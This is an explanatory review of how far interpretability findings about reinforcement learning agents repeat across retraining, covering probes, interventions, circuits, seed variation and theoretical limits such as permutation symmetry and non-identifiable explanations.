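# How reproducible are interpretability findings about reinforcement learning agents?

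## What an interpretability finding about an agent claims, and what it means to repeat it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Researchers have used it to train neural networks that play chess, cross mazes and solve box-pushing puzzles. Training sets the thousands or millions of numerical weights that determine a network's behaviour. Interpretability research tries to explain how the network produces that behaviour by studying the weights and the signals that pass through them. Some of this research reports plans, goals and look-ahead inside trained agents. These findings often come from a single trained network, and training again from a different random start can produce a different network. Whether a finding can be reproduced therefore depends on what it claims and which parts of the work are repeated.

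### An agent that walks to a goal

In a simple example, a five-by-five board has one goal square, whose position changes from game to game. At each step, a neural network receives a picture of the board and chooses one of four moves. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal adds 10. The network is the *agent*, the board with its rules is the *environment*, and one game is an *episode*. The *return* is the total reward over an episode, so an agent that reaches the goal in six moves has a return of 9.4, and one that takes twenty moves has a return of 8. The *policy* is the agent's rule for turning what it observes into actions. Here, it gives a probability for each of the four moves.

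Training starts from random weights, so the first episodes are aimless. After each batch of episodes, the learning algorithm adjusts the weights to make moves that led to higher returns more probable, and the agent plays again with the adjusted policy. A *training seed* is the number that fixes the random choices in a run: the starting weights, the goal positions and the moves that the agent samples from its probabilities. The agent's moves determine which positions it sees next, so an early difference between runs with different seeds also changes the data that each run learns from. A *checkpoint* is one saved set of weights, and the *training recipe* is everything that specifies a run apart from the seed, namely the algorithm, code, settings and environment.

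A training run can vary even when its random seed is fixed. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for agents that defend simulated computer networks, examined the published training code of one such agent, KEEP. The code sets the seed in its main process but not in the worker processes that play the episodes, so the seed does not control the randomness in the agent's moves during training.

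Versions of an environment can also differ in ways that a one-line description of the task would hide. Two papers study agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The puzzle is the same to a human player, but the two networks receive different inputs. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) gives its agent an 8-by-8 board in symbolic form, with seven numbers for every square. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) uses a 10-by-10 colour image whose outer ring is always wall.

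### How researchers look inside

Suppose the grid agent now walks efficiently to the goal, and we want to know whether it works out its route in advance. When a picture of the board passes through the network, each layer produces a list of numbers called its *activations*. Most of the available tools read or alter these numbers.

A *linear probe* tests whether a concept is readable from the activations. The researcher runs the agent for many episodes, saves the activations of one layer at every step, and labels them with the concept of interest, for instance the direction in which the agent will next leave a given square (up, down, left, right, or never). The label comes from watching the rest of the episode. The probe learns a list of weights *w*ₖ for each class *k* and computes a score from the activations *g*:

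*l*ₖ = *w*ₖ · *g*

The prediction is the class with the highest score. Bush and colleagues built probes of this kind to predict the direction from which the agent will next step onto a square and the direction in which a box will next leave it. Their smallest probe reads 32 activations at one square and has only 160 weights, so it can do little computation beyond reading the activations. They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes, tested them on 1,000 more, and ran a baseline in which the probe read the raw board instead of the activations. The probes on the activations did far better than the baseline. If the baseline had done as well, the network would have added nothing to what the board already supplied.

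The choice of probe can change the finding. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tried to reconstruct a grid map from the activations of a language model that was navigating it. Linear probes reached only 39.1% accuracy and did worse than non-linear ones, which the study takes as a sign that the network stores the map in non-linear form. Another possible explanation, given in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), is that a flexible probe may itself compute the concept from signals in the activations. One safeguard is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real labels.

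Even a clean probe result establishes only that the information is present. To find out whether the agent uses it, researchers make an *intervention*: they change the activations and see whether behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. The simplest way is to add the probe's own direction,

*g*′ = *g* + *w*ₖ

so that on the grid one would add the "up" vector at the agent's square and watch where it goes. Bush and colleagues used such additions to make their agent take the longer of two routes. They compared the result with random vectors of similar size, because any large push can disturb a network. At the last layer the probe's vectors sent a box the long way round in 80.6% of attempts and random vectors in 4.1%.

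Taufeeque and colleagues used a more measured push, the smallest change to the activations *h* that lifts the probe's score to a chosen level α. With *p* for the probe's weights,

*h*′ = *h* + *p* · max(0, α − *h* · *p*) / ‖*p*‖²

Their results show that a probe can read a concept from a network even when intervening on that concept rarely changes the agent's action as intended. A probe for the agent's own future direction scored 72.3 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, but intervening on that concept changed the action accordingly in only 7.1% of cases. For the direction of the boxes, the figures were 86.4 and 49.3%. Agents of this type may still use the first concept, since Bush and colleagues steered theirs with a close relative of it in at least nine out of ten attempts, on hand-built levels with two open routes. A causal effect depends on the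 network, the levels and the kind of intervention.

*Activation patching* tests how much a group of activations affects an agent's choice, without using a probe. For example, a researcher might use two boards that are identical except that the goal is above the agent on board A and to its left on board B. The researcher runs the agent on both boards, then runs it on A again while overwriting one group of activations with the values saved from B. *M* is the network's score for "up" minus its score for "left". If *M* is 3 on A, −3 on B and −2 in the patched run, the patch has reproduced (−2 − 3)/(−3 − 3), or five sixths, of the difference between the boards. Most of the information that determines the choice between these two moves therefore passes through that group of activations, but the experiment doesn't show how it is encoded there.

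*Ablation* means setting a group of activations to zero or to their average and measuring how much performance falls. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing this fall with the fall from ablating random groups of the same size. A large fall shows that the agent needs the group for something. If performance doesn't fall, the result is harder to interpret, because a second pathway may carry the same information.

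A *saliency map* shows which parts of the input affect the output. It commonly measures how strongly the score of the chosen move responds to a small change in each pixel, and colours the picture accordingly. On the grid, the goal and the agent's own square would probably light up. The map does not show what the network does with those parts. According to Barez and colleagues, different methods can produce substantially different maps for the same decision, and some methods are insensitive to the network's weights. Bush and colleagues avoided saliency maps because reading them can be subjective.

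A *circuit* is a subset of the network's components and connections that together produce a behaviour. In the grid agent, it might consist of units that locate the goal, units that compare the goal's position with the agent's, and the connections from these units to the "up" output. One automated search works backwards from the output, patching each connection and deleting it if the effect falls below a threshold that the researcher sets, so a different threshold can leave a different circuit. Researchers can then test whether the circuit is sufficient, meaning that the behaviour survives when activations from another board replace everything outside the circuit, and whether it is necessary, meaning that ablating it destroys the behaviour. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour, and that few circuits are small, necessary and sufficient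 at once.

Probes can find only what the researcher thought to label. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller-purpose network that searches for concepts without labels. It learns a large dictionary *D* and rewrites each activation vector *h* as a combination of a few dictionary entries, by minimising

‖*h* − *Dz*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most entries of *z* at zero. Researchers then look at the boards on which an entry is active and give it a name such as "goal above". The name is a guess until an intervention tests it. Several dictionaries may also fit the same activations about equally well. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers retrain an autoencoder on the same data with a new seed, often fewer than half of its entries recur.

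That last seed belongs to the analysis, but readers can easily mistake it for a training seed. For example, Bush and colleagues trained five copies of each probe on the same agent, using a different seed for each copy. The spread among the copies shows how stable the probing is, but it can't show what probing a retrained agent would find.

### Claims about a checkpoint, a recipe and agents in general

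Most of these results come down to a number, such as an F1 score or the success rate of an intervention. One can write it as

*R* = *F*(*s*, *c*, *e*, *a*)

where *s* is the training seed, *c* the code with its settings and network architecture, *e* the environment and its version, and *a* the *analysis specification*, meaning the data, method, metric and thresholds of the interpretability work. The length of training counts among the settings, and it can matter. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), linear probes could read subgoals from a network trained on a grid world, but near the output layer they got worse once training had passed 100,000 steps.

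A *checkpoint claim* concerns one set of weights: this network represents its next moves. A *recipe claim* concerns what the recipe tends to produce, so it is about the whole range of *R* as *s* varies. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, drew this line for the language model BERT, calling the two things the "artifact" and the "procedure". Most published work on such models used a few released checkpoints, and the reason is easy to see: the team trained BERT afresh 25 times, and each run took about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips. They summarise a recipe by its average over seeds. If *L*(*s*) is the result for seed *s*, the estimate from *n* seeds is

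θ̂ = (1/*n*) Σ *L*(*s*ⱼ)

and they find its uncertainty by resampling the seeds and the test examples separately. The second kind of resampling cannot stand in for the first. Taufeeque and colleagues give the F1 of their box-direction probe as 86.4 ± 0.1, a margin that comes from resampling data from one network. It shows how precisely they measured that network. It puts no bounds on the next one.

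Back on the grid, suppose that the direction probe scores 0.9 on one agent, that the same probe fails on random labels, and that the intervention works. This is good evidence for a checkpoint claim. As evidence about the recipe it is a sample of one. If a share *q* of all agents from the recipe have the property, then *n* independently trained agents will all show it with probability *qⁿ*, and requiring that probability to be at least 5% gives

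*q* ≥ 0.05^(1/*n*)

A single success is thus compatible with a recipe in which only one agent in twenty has the property. Ten successes out of ten raise the lower bound on that share to 74%. Both figures assume that nobody picked the agents for their results.

Suppose instead that eight of the ten agents score 0.9 and the other two score 0.3. The average is 0.78, which is no agent's score. Averaging is suitable for estimating expected performance, but judging whether a mechanism is present also requires looking at the spread, and it is legitimate to make a recipe claim that the mechanism appears in "eight agents in ten".

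Claims about agents in general also cover agents trained with other code and in other environments. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) treats this as a sampling problem. A researcher may simply describe a single network, but anyone who generalises from it has to say which population it represents. Trott finds no clear principles for choosing a representative sample of language models, and there are none for agents either. How much evidence a claim needs also depends on its wording. Bush and colleagues conclude that agents without an explicit model of their environment *can* learn to plan, and one sound example is enough to support that. They add evidence from other architectures and a second game, but leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

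Someone who relies on a finding for safety needs to know which kind of claim it is, because a checkpoint claim covers only the weights that researchers examined and no longer applies after the next training run. A recipe claim gives some reason to expect the same result in the next agent trained that way, but if the recipe has exceptions, someone still has to check.

### Five ways to repeat a finding

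The usual terms don't help much in distinguishing kinds of repetition. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar, 2024) cites a review of 34 different definitions of "reproducibility", "replication" and related terms. Some fields use the two words in opposite senses, and ACM swapped its own definitions of them in 2020 (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*). The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "reproducibility" for consistent results from the same data and code, and "replicability" for consistent results from studies that each gather their own data. Even this distinction is ambiguous for agents, because new data may mean new episodes from the same network or a new network, so it is clearer to name a repetition by what changes.

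| Grade | What changes | What failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Nothing: same analysis code, same checkpoint | A missing file, uncontrolled randomness in the analysis, or an error in the published account |
| Reanalysis | The analysis specification *a* | The claim depended on the analyst's choices |
| Retraining test | The training seed *s* | The finding belongs to one checkpoint, or to only some of the recipe's agents |
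| Reimplementation test | The code *c*, written independently, and with it *s* | Some detail of the original code matters to the finding |
| Transfer test | The environment *e* or the architecture within *c*, and with it *s* | The finding has a narrower scope than hoped |

A rerun is a weak test because, as *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) points out, the same code on the same data may return the same wrong result. A reanalysis is a stronger test, and because the network stays fixed, a failure cannot be due to a different agent. On the grid, a reanalysis might test the probe on boards with the goal in a corner, or replace the additive push with the measured one.

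A retraining test keeps the analysis procedure but fits a new probe to each new agent, because nothing in training makes unit 12 of one network do the same job as unit 12 of another. Trott lists five senses in which two networks might contain the same component: the components may have the same function, sit at the same depth, appear at the same stage of training, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy the same region of the space of weights. A finding can repeat in some of these senses but not others. Trott studied components that attend to the preceding word or word fragment in the language model Pythia, using nine seeds at each of four model sizes. These components emerged very consistently at around 1,000 training steps, but their position varied considerably more. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports the same pattern in seeds of the smallest model. A retraining test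 of "the agent has a goal detector in layer 2" can therefore find a goal detector in a different layer.

Reimplementing a method can reveal details that its written description omits. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) cites a 2018 replication of reinforcement learning results in which the seed and the reward scale significantly changed the apparent size of the reported improvements. Sometimes even the original training procedure is uncertain. KEEP's repository doesn't show that the released checkpoint came from a run of the released training code, and the action-choosing part of the network has 459,783 parameters in that code but 476,167 in the checkpoint. The code also generates 25 episodes per update and learns from five, all on a single network layout. Retraining KEEP with this code unchanged would therefore test a procedure that may never have produced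 the released agent.

A reimplementation or a transfer also effectively changes the seed, because the same seed number produces different random draws in different programs. With only one agent on each side, a disagreement could come from the code or from chance, and distinguishing them requires several seeds on both sides.

Desai and colleagues rank types of validation by rigour and hold that, when results conflict, the more rigorous type should generally take precedence. For agents, that rule works only when both tests address the same claim. If the direction probe fails on agents trained on a larger board, the checkpoint claim about the five-by-five agent is unaffected. The failure may still be informative, because the National Academies count the discovery of an unknown source of variation among the useful outcomes of a failed replication. But if a reanalysis of the original agent shows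 that the probe was computing the direction by itself, that result removes the original evidence for the checkpoint claim and any support that evidence gave to wider claims.

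## What theory says about how far a finding can repeat

Researchers have no reason to expect some details of a trained network to recur in a retrained one, even if they measured those details carefully. The simplest example is a unit's index within its layer.

### The same function from different units

Consider a cut-down version of the grid agent. The goal always lies *u* rows above the agent and *l* columns to its left, and the network only chooses between "up" and "left". It has two hidden units, meaning units between the input and the output, and it outputs *M*, the score for "up" minus the score for "left". Three possible sets of weights give these networks:

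| Network | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output *M* | Units at *u* = 3, *l* = 1 | *M* | *M* after ablating unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | max(0, *u* − *l*) | max(0, *l* − *u*) | unit 1 − unit 2 | 2, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B | max(0, *l* − *u*) | max(0, *u* − *l*) | unit 2 − unit 1 | 0, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | max(0, *u*) | max(0, *l*) | unit 1 − unit 2 | 3, 1 | 2 | −1 |

All three compute *M* = *u* − *l* on every such board, so they play identically. B is A with its two units swapped. Reordering the units of a hidden layer, together with their connections, leaves the network's function unchanged, a property called *permutation symmetry*. A layer of *n* units has *n*! orderings, or 3,628,800 for ten units. Training normally draws every unit's starting weights from the same distribution and updates them all by the same rule, so every ordering is equally likely. So "Neuron 17 detects the goal" can be true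 as a checkpoint claim but is meaningless as a recipe claim.

The last column shows how this can spoil a retraining test. If a researcher finds that unit 1 of A carries the preference for "up", then ablates unit 1 of B and sees no change, the finding will seem not to repeat, even though B contains exactly the same mechanism.

Units of this type can also change scale. Multiplying the incoming weights of A's unit 1 by ten and dividing its outgoing weight by ten leaves *M* unchanged but raises the activation from 2 to 20, so a threshold such as "active above 5" may not carry over either. Layers, unlike units, cannot simply trade places, because each layer takes its input from the one before it. A claim that goal detectors sit in the early layers could therefore hold across seeds.

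No reordering or rescaling turns A into C. A has a unit that compares the two distances, while C carries them separately and compares them only at the output. The functional claim "one hidden unit is active only when the goal is further up than left" is therefore true of A and B but false of C. Stating a finding in terms of function makes it possible for the finding to repeat, but doesn't guarantee that it will, even in networks that behave identically.

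### Properties that could correspond across networks

Trott calls the five senses in which two networks may share a component *axes of correspondence*. The idea comes from neurophysiology, where researchers generalise about types of cell even though the wiring differs between animals. Applied to agents from one recipe, the axes would give claims like these:

| Axis | Example of a claim |
|---|---|
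| Functional | Each agent has a unit that compares the two distances |
| Positional | The unit lies about halfway through the layers |
| Developmental | The unit appears after about 20,000 episodes |
| Relational | The unit reads from goal detectors in the preceding layer |
| Configurational | The unit's weights lie in the same region of weight space |

Trott thinks function is probably the only axis on which two components must agree to count as doing the same thing, though agreement on the others strengthens the case. Trott's test on Pythia covered timing and position. The growth of attention to the preceding token correlated at 0.99 on average between seeds of the same model size, and at 0.95 between sizes. But Trott identified the components by where they attend and did not test what they contribute to the model's predictions, so the result does not establish whether they agree in function.

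One objection is that automated tools will soon analyse each new network directly, making generalisation unnecessary. Trott replies that researchers would still need a vocabulary for describing which networks resemble each other, and in what respect. For safety work, the objection is stronger than Trott allows, because a developer who could reliably check every checkpoint before release would not need recipe claims. Reliable checking is difficult, though, because several different explanations of the same network can pass the usual checks.

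### Several explanations of one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the field's own criteria single out one explanation of a given behaviour. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data can fix its parameters uniquely. The paper applies the term to explanations, each consisting of an algorithm and its location in the network. Two explanations are incompatible if they address the same behaviour at the same level of simplification but propose different algorithms, or put the same algorithm in different places. If two incompatible explanations both meet the criteria, the criteria do not identify a unique explanation.

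Méloux and colleagues use the example of a network with two hidden layers of three units each. It computes XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is small enough to search exhaustively, and they searched it in two ways.

One search started by running every possible circuit as a network in its own right, and 85 of them reproduced XOR perfectly. For each of these, it then listed the ways the units' activations could be consistently read as logic gates, such as AND and OR. There were 536 such readings per circuit on average, or more than 45,000 altogether.

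The other search began with algorithms. Many formulas compute XOR, including "either input, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The team took two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units that could hold their intermediate steps. They tested each placement of the steps by changing a step in the algorithm, making the matching change in the network, and comparing the outputs. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in a total of 159 placements.

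The raw counts somewhat overstate the problem because they count the same algorithm again when it appears in a different place, and a reader may not care where it appears. The finding that two different algorithms both passed a causal test is harder to dismiss. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit-based explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions.

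These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that larger ones may behave differently, but they ask for a reason to expect the problem to disappear. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the final layers alone. Studies of pretrained language models have found similar results. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports several faithful circuits with little overlap for one task, and Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found separate groups of neurons that could each flip the same answer.

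A pragmatist can reply that none of this matters if the rival explanations predict behaviour equally well and give equal control over it. Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, for example, posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. The evidence on whether rival circuits are equivalent in this sense is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found structurally different circuits to be functionally interchangeable, while *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) found almost no functional agreement between circuits that came from different reasonable analysis settings. Whether the reply holds also depends on what the explanations are used for. A safety argument usually needs predictions for new boards, and two explanations may disagree about those even if they agree on every board that researchers tried.

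Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to test whether two networks share an algorithm without identifying it. They make variants of each network by altering components that have no causal effect on the behaviour, and check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. If there is no consistent difference, the score is near 1 and the two networks count as equivalent. On a task with known solutions, different sorting-based algorithms scored 0.43 against one another on average, and 0.01 against counting-based algorithms.

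A test of this kind could suit retrained agents because it doesn't match units one by one, but it requires knowing which components play no part in the behaviour, which presupposes a circuit. The result also depends on the chosen level of detail, since two sorting procedures can be the same algorithm at one level and different at another.

### Equal scores, different models

Networks trained the same way may also compute different things, even when their scores match. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. This becomes a problem when those models behave differently on data from outside that distribution.

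They illustrate this with a simple epidemic model, in which β is the transmission rate and *D* is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, and early data reveal only that difference. The rate is 0.2 a day both when β = 0.3 and *D* = 10 and when β = 0.7 and *D* = 2. The two settings fit the first weeks equally well, but the share of the population infected at the peak is about 30% in the first case and 5% in the second. A fitting procedure can return either setting, depending on where it started.

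Neural networks show the same pattern. D'Amour and colleagues trained a standard image classifier 50 times, changing only the seed. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones. The spread suggests that the training procedure did not determine how well the model would handle pixelated images, since a bad shortcut rewarded by the training data would be expected to appear in every copy.

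All 50 copies learned from the same images, but reinforcement learning agents don't share training data in this way, because each agent's policy determines what data it sees. Suppose the goal is three rows up and three columns to the left. There are 20 shortest routes, each with a return of 9.4. An agent that favours "up" early in training will mostly visit different squares from one that favours "left". Both can end training with the same return, which is little evidence of how either would act on squares it rarely visits.

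Networks A and C from the first table agree whenever the goal is above and to the left, but they can differ when it is elsewhere. If the goal is one row below and three columns to the right, *u* is −1 and *l* is −3, so A outputs 2 and still prefers "up" to "left", while C outputs 0 and has no preference. Training without such boards could not have distinguished them.

*Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes runs of one algorithm on a small grid with two goals, where moves don't always go as intended. The runs produced two different policies, one tending towards the left goal and the other towards the right. Eaton, Hussing and colleagues attribute such differences to sampling noise, incomplete coverage of the environment and differences in exploration. Both policies may be close to optimal, though this is often hard to tell in practice.

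### What it would take to guarantee the same agent

Eaton and colleagues wanted algorithms that provably return the same policy twice. They build on a definition that Impagliazzo and colleagues gave in 2022. Let *r* be the algorithm's internal randomness, and let *S*₁ and *S*₂ be two independent samples of data from the same source. The algorithm 𝒜 is ρ-replicable if

Pr[𝒜(*S*₁; *r*) ≠ 𝒜(*S*₂; *r*)] ≤ ρ

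Under this definition, two runs with the same internal randomness *r* but fresh samples give the same output with probability at least 1 − ρ. In reinforcement learning, the output is the policy. A retraining test is stricter because a new training seed also changes *r*. An algorithm could satisfy the definition perfectly and still produce a different agent for every *r*.

The main technique is to round estimates to a grid whose position is random but shared between the runs. Suppose two runs estimate the value of a square as 0.498 and 0.503. Rounding both to a grid with spacing 0.1 gives the same number unless a rounding boundary falls between them. Because the grid's position is random, the probability of that is 0.005/0.1, or 5%. Rounding can change each estimate by up to 0.05.

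With this device, Eaton and colleagues proved replicability for *tabular* problems, in which the algorithm can list every state and action. They gave two algorithms, one that can sample any state and action at will and one that has to explore. Both return near-optimal policies with high probability. For the exploring algorithm, the bound on the number of samples grows with the seventh power of the number of state–action pairs. A grid with 25 squares and four moves has 100 pairs, which contributes a factor of 10¹⁴. These are worst-case bounds, and later work by Hopkins and colleagues reduced the extra samples needed for replicability in the tabular case to few or none.

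Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, extended the guarantees to problems too large to list. They assume that rewards and transitions are linear functions of *d* known features of each state and action. For an agent that explores, with episodes of *H* steps and a permitted loss of ε in return, the bound on the number of episodes grows as

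*d*⁵⁶ *H*⁶² / (ε⁴⁴ ρ²)

apart from a logarithmic factor. With only two features, the first term is already about 7 × 10¹⁶. Their experiments needed far less data.

These theorems don't cover deep agents, for reasons that matter to interpretability. The linear result takes the features as given, but a deep agent learns its own, and those learned features are what interpretability researchers study. Eaton and colleagues leave replicable feature learning as an open problem. The linear proof also relies on a form of regression with a single best solution, so two runs on similar data give similar solutions, which rounding can make identical. A deep network has no single best set of weights, because reordering the *n* units in one hidden layer already gives *n*! equally good sets.

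Eaton and colleagues rounded the action values of deep agents on two Atari games, and agents from different seeds then chose the same action more often. On Breakout, rounding alone led agents to agree on poor actions, but adding regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme weights, restored the return. Agreement in actions is useful for predicting behaviour, but it doesn't establish that the agents work the same way internally, as networks A and C show.

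### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many interpretability findings fail to generalise because the claims go beyond the kind of evidence behind them. They use Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which ranks questions on three rungs. The lowest rung, association, is about whether A goes together with B. The second, intervention, is about whether changing A changes B. The third, counterfactuals, is about whether changing A would have changed B in one particular case. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one.

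Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. If a layer's activations predict refusal, refusal can be read from that layer, but the layer may not produce it. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the intervention works under the tested conditions. Other pathways might have the same effect, and the intervention might fail on a new kind of harmful prompt. The counterfactual question is what change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it wrongly answered. Even a correct answer applies only to that prompt, unless researchers also have a causal model that links it to others.

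For the grid agent, a probe gives evidence of association and an intervention gives evidence of a causal effect. Neither experiment can show that the circuit is unique, which the claim "This is *the* circuit that plans the route" also requires.

Joshi and colleagues want evidence not only to be on the right rung but also to show which alternative explanations remain possible. They use the term *equivalence class* for a set of explanations that the available tests cannot tell apart. For example, if a sparse autoencoder only has to reconstruct activations, someone can mix its entries by any reversible rule, undo the mixing in the decoder, and get exactly the same reconstruction. An entry that meant "goal above" would then be a blend of several concepts. The sparsity penalty makes some blends score worse but does not guarantee a unique answer. Some results in the field guarantee recovery up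 to reordering and rescaling, the same two changes that separate A from its equivalents, but they need data in which the concepts vary enough.

Joshi and colleagues also make this argument against the pragmatic view. They say that success on a test task is informative about other tasks only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail elsewhere. That seems right for safety uses, where the untested situation is often the one that matters. The standard is also demanding, and they concede that counterfactual guarantees are exceptionally difficult to obtain.

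In an annotation of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half could be read as stronger than the method supported. The figure is rough because it depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use without any causal meaning.

The ladder limits what one experiment can support, but it doesn't show how many of a recipe's agents share the result. If a probe can predict the next move from the activations of ten retrained agents, that supports a recipe claim about what the activations contain. To support a recipe claim that those activations steer the agents, researchers would need to repeat the intervention on all ten.

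## How much agents differ when training is repeated

There are theoretical reasons to expect retrained agents to differ, but they don't establish by how much. Most measurements are of return, because every training run already records it. Researchers have been concerned about these differences since 2017, when they found that published scores for the same algorithm disagreed widely. They have since traced such disagreements to seeds, hardware, code and environment versions.

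### New seeds

In *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017) trained agents to move two simulated bodies, a flat two-legged runner called HalfCheetah and a single hopping leg called Hopper. One of their algorithms was trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far each update can change the policy. After tuning its settings, they ran ten trials on each body, changing only the random seed. They then randomly split each body's ten trials into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group, which plot return against training time.

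On HalfCheetah, the averages of the two groups of five runs differed enough to look like results from two different algorithms. A t-test, which measures how unlikely so large a gap would be if both groups came from the same distribution, gave p = 0.0016. On Hopper, the gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) presents the HalfCheetah split again with an identical t-statistic, so the two papers describe one experiment. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, and both papers show only one. The experiment therefore shows that a misleading comparison can happen, but not how often it does.

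Researchers commonly averaged five or fewer training runs, and some reported only the best of a larger number. Islam and colleagues found published code that searched for the best seed. The spread between runs also varied greatly between algorithms and tasks, so a narrow spread for one combination is weak evidence that another will have one. Using five runs of each, Henderson and colleagues estimated 95% confidence intervals for average return of 2,854 to 3,076 for TRPO on Hopper and 3,664 to 6,574 for deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) on HalfCheetah.

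Some apparent differences between agents come from testing each one on too few games. Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, trained agents on five Atari games with three algorithms, using ten seeds for each combination, and had each trained agent play 100 games. For one combination of game and algorithm, all ten agents had similar score distributions. A researcher who sampled only a few games from each would have seen apparent differences between seeds that came from variation within each agent. On Q\*bert, the scores of agents trained with one algorithm clustered around two separate values, and the mean, 2,425, was among the scores they obtained least often. Playing more games with a trained agent takes far less computation than training another one, so this source of confusion is easy to remove.

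In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) examined how far conclusions from a few runs can be trusted. They studied five algorithms designed for a benchmark of 26 Atari games, in which an agent learns from only two to three hours of play per game. Published comparisons on this benchmark had mostly used three or five runs. The researchers ran each algorithm 100 times, then repeatedly drew smaller samples from those runs.

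The usual summary of an algorithm's performance was the median of its average scores on each game. For two of the algorithms, DER and OTR, resampling by Agarwal and colleagues suggested that the true order might be the reverse of the published one. Getting a dependable median took 50 to 100 runs, and two sets of 100 runs of the same algorithm could still have medians that differed by 20%. Inconsistent scoring also distorted comparisons. A third algorithm, CURL, had appeared to beat DER because its score came from the best point in training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it came out well ahead.

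*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* recommends replacing the median with the *interquartile mean*, which pools the scores from all games and runs, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. Suppose the scores are 0, 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.6, 1.3, 2 and 12, where 0 is random play and 1 is human play. The mean is 2.05, mostly because of the 12. The median is 0.5, and it would stay the same if the 1.3 were a 5. The interquartile mean is 0.6, the average of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.3. It resists outliers and needs fewer runs than the median to detect the same improvement.

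The interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarters of runs, is a sensible way to compare algorithms but a poor way to summarise an interpretability finding in a safety argument, because the discarded runs may include the agents that matter. If two of ten retrained agents lack a mechanism, trimming could remove both from the summary. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the *performance profile*, which suits this purpose better. It plots the share of runs that score above each threshold, and a similar plot could show the share of retrained agents in which a probe exceeds each level of accuracy.

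Recent work still treats seed variation as a live problem. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) describes results from a few seeds as highly variable and reports a 95% confidence interval for the mean,

μ ± 1.96 σ/√*n*

where μ is the average over *n* runs and σ is their standard deviation. The interval narrows as runs accumulate, since it expresses uncertainty about the average. The standard deviation expresses how much individual agents differ, and more runs don't make it shrink. Anyone who wants to predict the next agent needs the standard deviation. The formula is also optimistic for small samples: with five runs, the usual correction replaces 1.96 with 2.78.

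### The same seed twice

Training again with the same seed may not give the same agent either. In *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) studied deep Q-learning, which trains a network called a DQN to estimate the return that would follow each available action. They first wrote a version that produced identical weights on every run on one machine, then reintroduced the sources of randomness one at a time. For each source, they trained five agents on the Atari game Breakout for 20 million steps each.

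| What varied between the five agents | Mean final score | Spread of final scores | Spread of best scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 146.7 | 0% | 0% |
| Rounding on the graphics processor | 126.5 | 12% | 6% |
| Random exploratory moves | 126.9 | 17% | 11% |
| Choice of stored experience for each update | 132.8 | 7% | 21% |
| Starting weights | 108.6 | 44% | 24% |
| Randomness in the game | 29.0 | 38% | 26% |

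The spread is the standard deviation divided by the mean. "Best scores" refers to the highest score each agent reached during training.

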